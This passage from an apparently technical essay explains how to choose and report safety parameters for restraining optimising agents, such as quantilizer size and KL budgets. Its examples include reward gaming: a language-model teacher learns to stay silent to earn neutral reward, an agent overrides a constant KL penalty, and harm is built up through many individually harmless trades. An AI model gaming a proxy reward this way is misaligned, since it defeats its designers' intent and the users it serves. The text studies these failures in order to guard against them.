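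(k + b) · (1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.2, b = 0 and q = 0.3, the gain has to exceed 0.47. The original rewards give a gain of 1.33, which is enough, but the shrunken rewards give 0.0013, and changing q would not help. When rewards are never negative, a quantilizer's expected reward is at most 1/q times the base policy's average, m, so its gain is at most m·(1 − q)/q. Imitation therefore has the better guarantee whenever k + b exceeds m, as it does with the shrunken rewards, where m is 0.001.

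A defender of q can reply that the proxy reward is poor evidence about the stakes, because the designer already distrusts it. If a faulty proxy gives a reward of a million, an agent with a fixed β will treat the stakes as enormous and almost ignore its penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) encountered a milder version of this problem in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, when they trained a language model with a constant KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything, so they switched to a fixed KL budget.

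This reply shows that large rewards should not loosen the restraint, but small rewards may still be a reason to tighten it. If the proxy wrongly indicates that little is at stake, an agent that stays near the base policy forgoes a benefit but does no unusual harm. A designer can get this one-sided response by combining the two methods, so that the agent maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence and no action's probability may exceed p(a)/q. The table shows how often each agent picks "reckless".

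| Rewards | q = 0.3 | β = 1 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 33% | 43% | 33% |
| 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 | 33% | over 99.9% | 33% |

The cost bound of 1/q holds in every row of the last column, whatever the units. The designer still has to choose β in units of reward, but getting those units wrong can only move the agent between the base policy and the quantilizer.

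### The base policy behind the number

The gardener's rule of covering plants on the coldest tenth of nights works with any thermometer but not in every climate. A gardener following it in Singapore would cover tropical plants on warm nights, and one in Siberia would leave plants uncovered on nights of hard frost.

The smallest safe q for a quantilizer depends on how often its base policy causes disasters. Suppose a designer will accept a disaster once in 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer can raise a disaster's probability by a factor of up to 1/q, so the smallest q that guarantees this limit is the base policy's disaster rate divided by 0.001. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, q can be as low as 0.1. If it does so once in 2,000, q has to be at least 0.5. If it does so once in 500, no q is safe enough, because even q = 1, which imitates the base policy, exceeds the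 limit.

Even a guarantee is little help in predicting typical results. Of Carey's three tasks, only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because the omitted part of its reward was never positive. But quantilizing beat imitation only in Hopper.

When the base policy is a model of human behaviour, the effect of a KL budget also depends on how accurate that model is. Suppose people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent because it has not seen enough data to rule it out. An agent that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues prove that even when an agent and the humans the designer trusts both have small divergences from the same base policy, the agent's divergence from those humans has no upper limit.

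An experiment tested how much this matters, using Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for a chat of 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. A judge model rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

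An agent can make an event certain by diverging from its base policy by −ln P nats, where P is the event's probability under that policy. Ten nats is enough for any event with a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so their agent, which did this, was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the base policy.

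More training data may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern, the divergence needed for near-maximal reward in a new kind of situation depends mainly on how simple the goal and the situation are to describe. The divergence budget that would prevent near-maximal reward grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. No real model works this way, so the experiment is better evidence for current systems, though it covers only one task and a weak agent.

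The proposed remedy is a pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans gives it. If one of those models is right, the agent diverges from the humans no more than it diverges from the base policy, so a limit of 10 nats from the base policy also keeps it within 10 nats of the humans on any task. The base policy's probabilities may add up to less than 1, in which case the agent sometimes has to ask for help. When the remedy was proposed, nobody had a practical way to compute such a policy for a language model.

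The largest useful budget also depends on how many of the human comparisons behind the proxy reward are relevant to a prompt. The largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used has 300,000 comparisons. For a dataset of that size, their formula gives a maximum of 6.4 nats if one response in a thousand is relevant and 11.0 nats if one in ten is. Two tasks with equally large datasets could therefore need quite different budgets.

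### Many decisions

Taylor's example of repeated quantilizing has two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base policy picks both numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can treat the games as one decision or as two separate decisions.

If a quantilizer treats the two numbers as one decision, it ranks pairs by their total and samples from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If it treats them as separate decisions, it samples each number from its own top eighth, between 0.875 and 1. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the base policy does harm once in 64 times. The joint quantilizer does harm one time in eight, which multiplies the expected harm by 8. The separate quantilizers always do harm, which multiplies it by 64. They also have a higher average total, 1.875 compared with 1.667.

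To limit the separate quantilizers to a factor of 8 overall, the designer has to set q to the square root of 0.125, or 0.354, in each game. They then earn 1.646 on average. For N separate decisions, the q for each decision has to be the Nth root of the overall q. An agent that makes 100 decisions under an overall q of 0.1 needs q = 0.977 for each one, which is barely different from imitation.

This is too strict if every decision causes its own harm and the harms simply add up. Each decision's expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. Taylor warns against assuming that harms add up this way, using the example of an agent that buys or sells one share every minute. The base policy chooses between the two at random, so the agent can make neither choice more than twice as likely. If another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs the result as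 a program, an agent could write a dangerous program one trade at a time. No trade does any harm alone, so a limit on each trade gives no useful protection against the whole sequence. Quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this by itself, but adding up only the harm from single trades would not reveal the possibility.

Even when harms add up, the absolute risk grows with the number of decisions. A limit of one disaster per 100 decisions allows 10,000 disasters in a million decisions.

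KL budgets are easier to divide. When two choices are independent and their rewards add up, the best joint policy within a budget treats each choice separately. An agent that faces the four-action problem twice with a total budget of 1.07 nats behaves the same as one that has 0.536 nats each time. The designer loses no reward by splitting the budget equally, but must remember that the total grows with the number of choices.

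### Tokens and whole responses

A language model makes many decisions in a single response, because each token is a separate choice. The divergence of the whole response is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this sum to show that, if each token's divergence is limited to δ nats, the total over the tokens before token t can reach (t − 1)·δ. The paper compares successive versions of a model, but the same sum applies to departures from a fixed base policy.

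A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1 nat in a 100-token answer and 100 nats in 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Two designers who both report a budget of 0.01 may mean limits that differ by a factor of thousands.

The same confusion can arise with β. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.3 for it. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a much larger β of 5, but its version of DPO divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also does in its OLMo experiments. If both answers in a comparison have 50 tokens, a β of 5 in this version is equivalent to 0.1 in the standard one. At 500 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.01. In this version, the same β therefore restrains the whole response less as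 responses get longer.

Cohen and colleagues advise designers to think in terms of total divergence. Their silent teacher shows why an average per token can mislead. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few replies, because once the chat had fallen silent, the base model also predicted silence and further empty replies added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the chats without raising the total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had fallen.

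That result also shows that a fixed total budget, such as 20 nats, may permit more harm in a long episode than in a short one. The total caps how likely the agent can make any one unusual course of events, but once the agent has used the nats needed to start on that course, a longer chat gives it more time to continue.

Other work confirms that average divergence does not show where a model has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 83 per cent of token positions had almost no divergence under one training method, and more than 98 per cent under another. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the improvement in accuracy. If 2 per cent of tokens account for all the change, an average of 0.01 nats over all tokens is an average of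 0.5 nats over those 2 per cent.

Divergence in these models was highest near the start of a response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that early changes should have a stricter limit because they affect everything the model writes afterwards. Its method gives each token a limit that depends on the token's position and adds a cumulative budget for the text so far.

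### What to report with each setting

A designer who wants to reuse somebody else's setting needs the following information along with the number.

| Parameter | What to state alongside it |
| --- | --- |
| Quantile size, q | The base policy and how often it causes the harms that matter; whether the agent ranks single actions or whole episodes; the number of separate decisions |
| KL budget, ε | The base policy, and whether it is fixed; nats or bits; whether the limit applies to each token, each response or an average over prompts; the usual length of a response |
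| KL coefficient, β | The unit of reward or the spread of rewards under the base policy; for learned rewards, whose comparisons they came from; whether the method adds up or averages over tokens; the divergence that training actually reached |
| Impact coefficient, λ | The units of reward and of side effect; the state of the world that the side effect is measured from; the length of an episode |
| Pessimism coefficient, κ | The measure of uncertainty and its units; the number of reward models and how their training differed; the unit of reward, unless the penalty is a multiple of the reward's standard deviation |

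For the silent teacher, "10 nats" would become "at most 10 nats over a 256-token chat, measured from Mixtral's own predictions". Another designer could then see that the same limit would be looser per token in a shorter chat, and that it does not limit the distance from human teachers.
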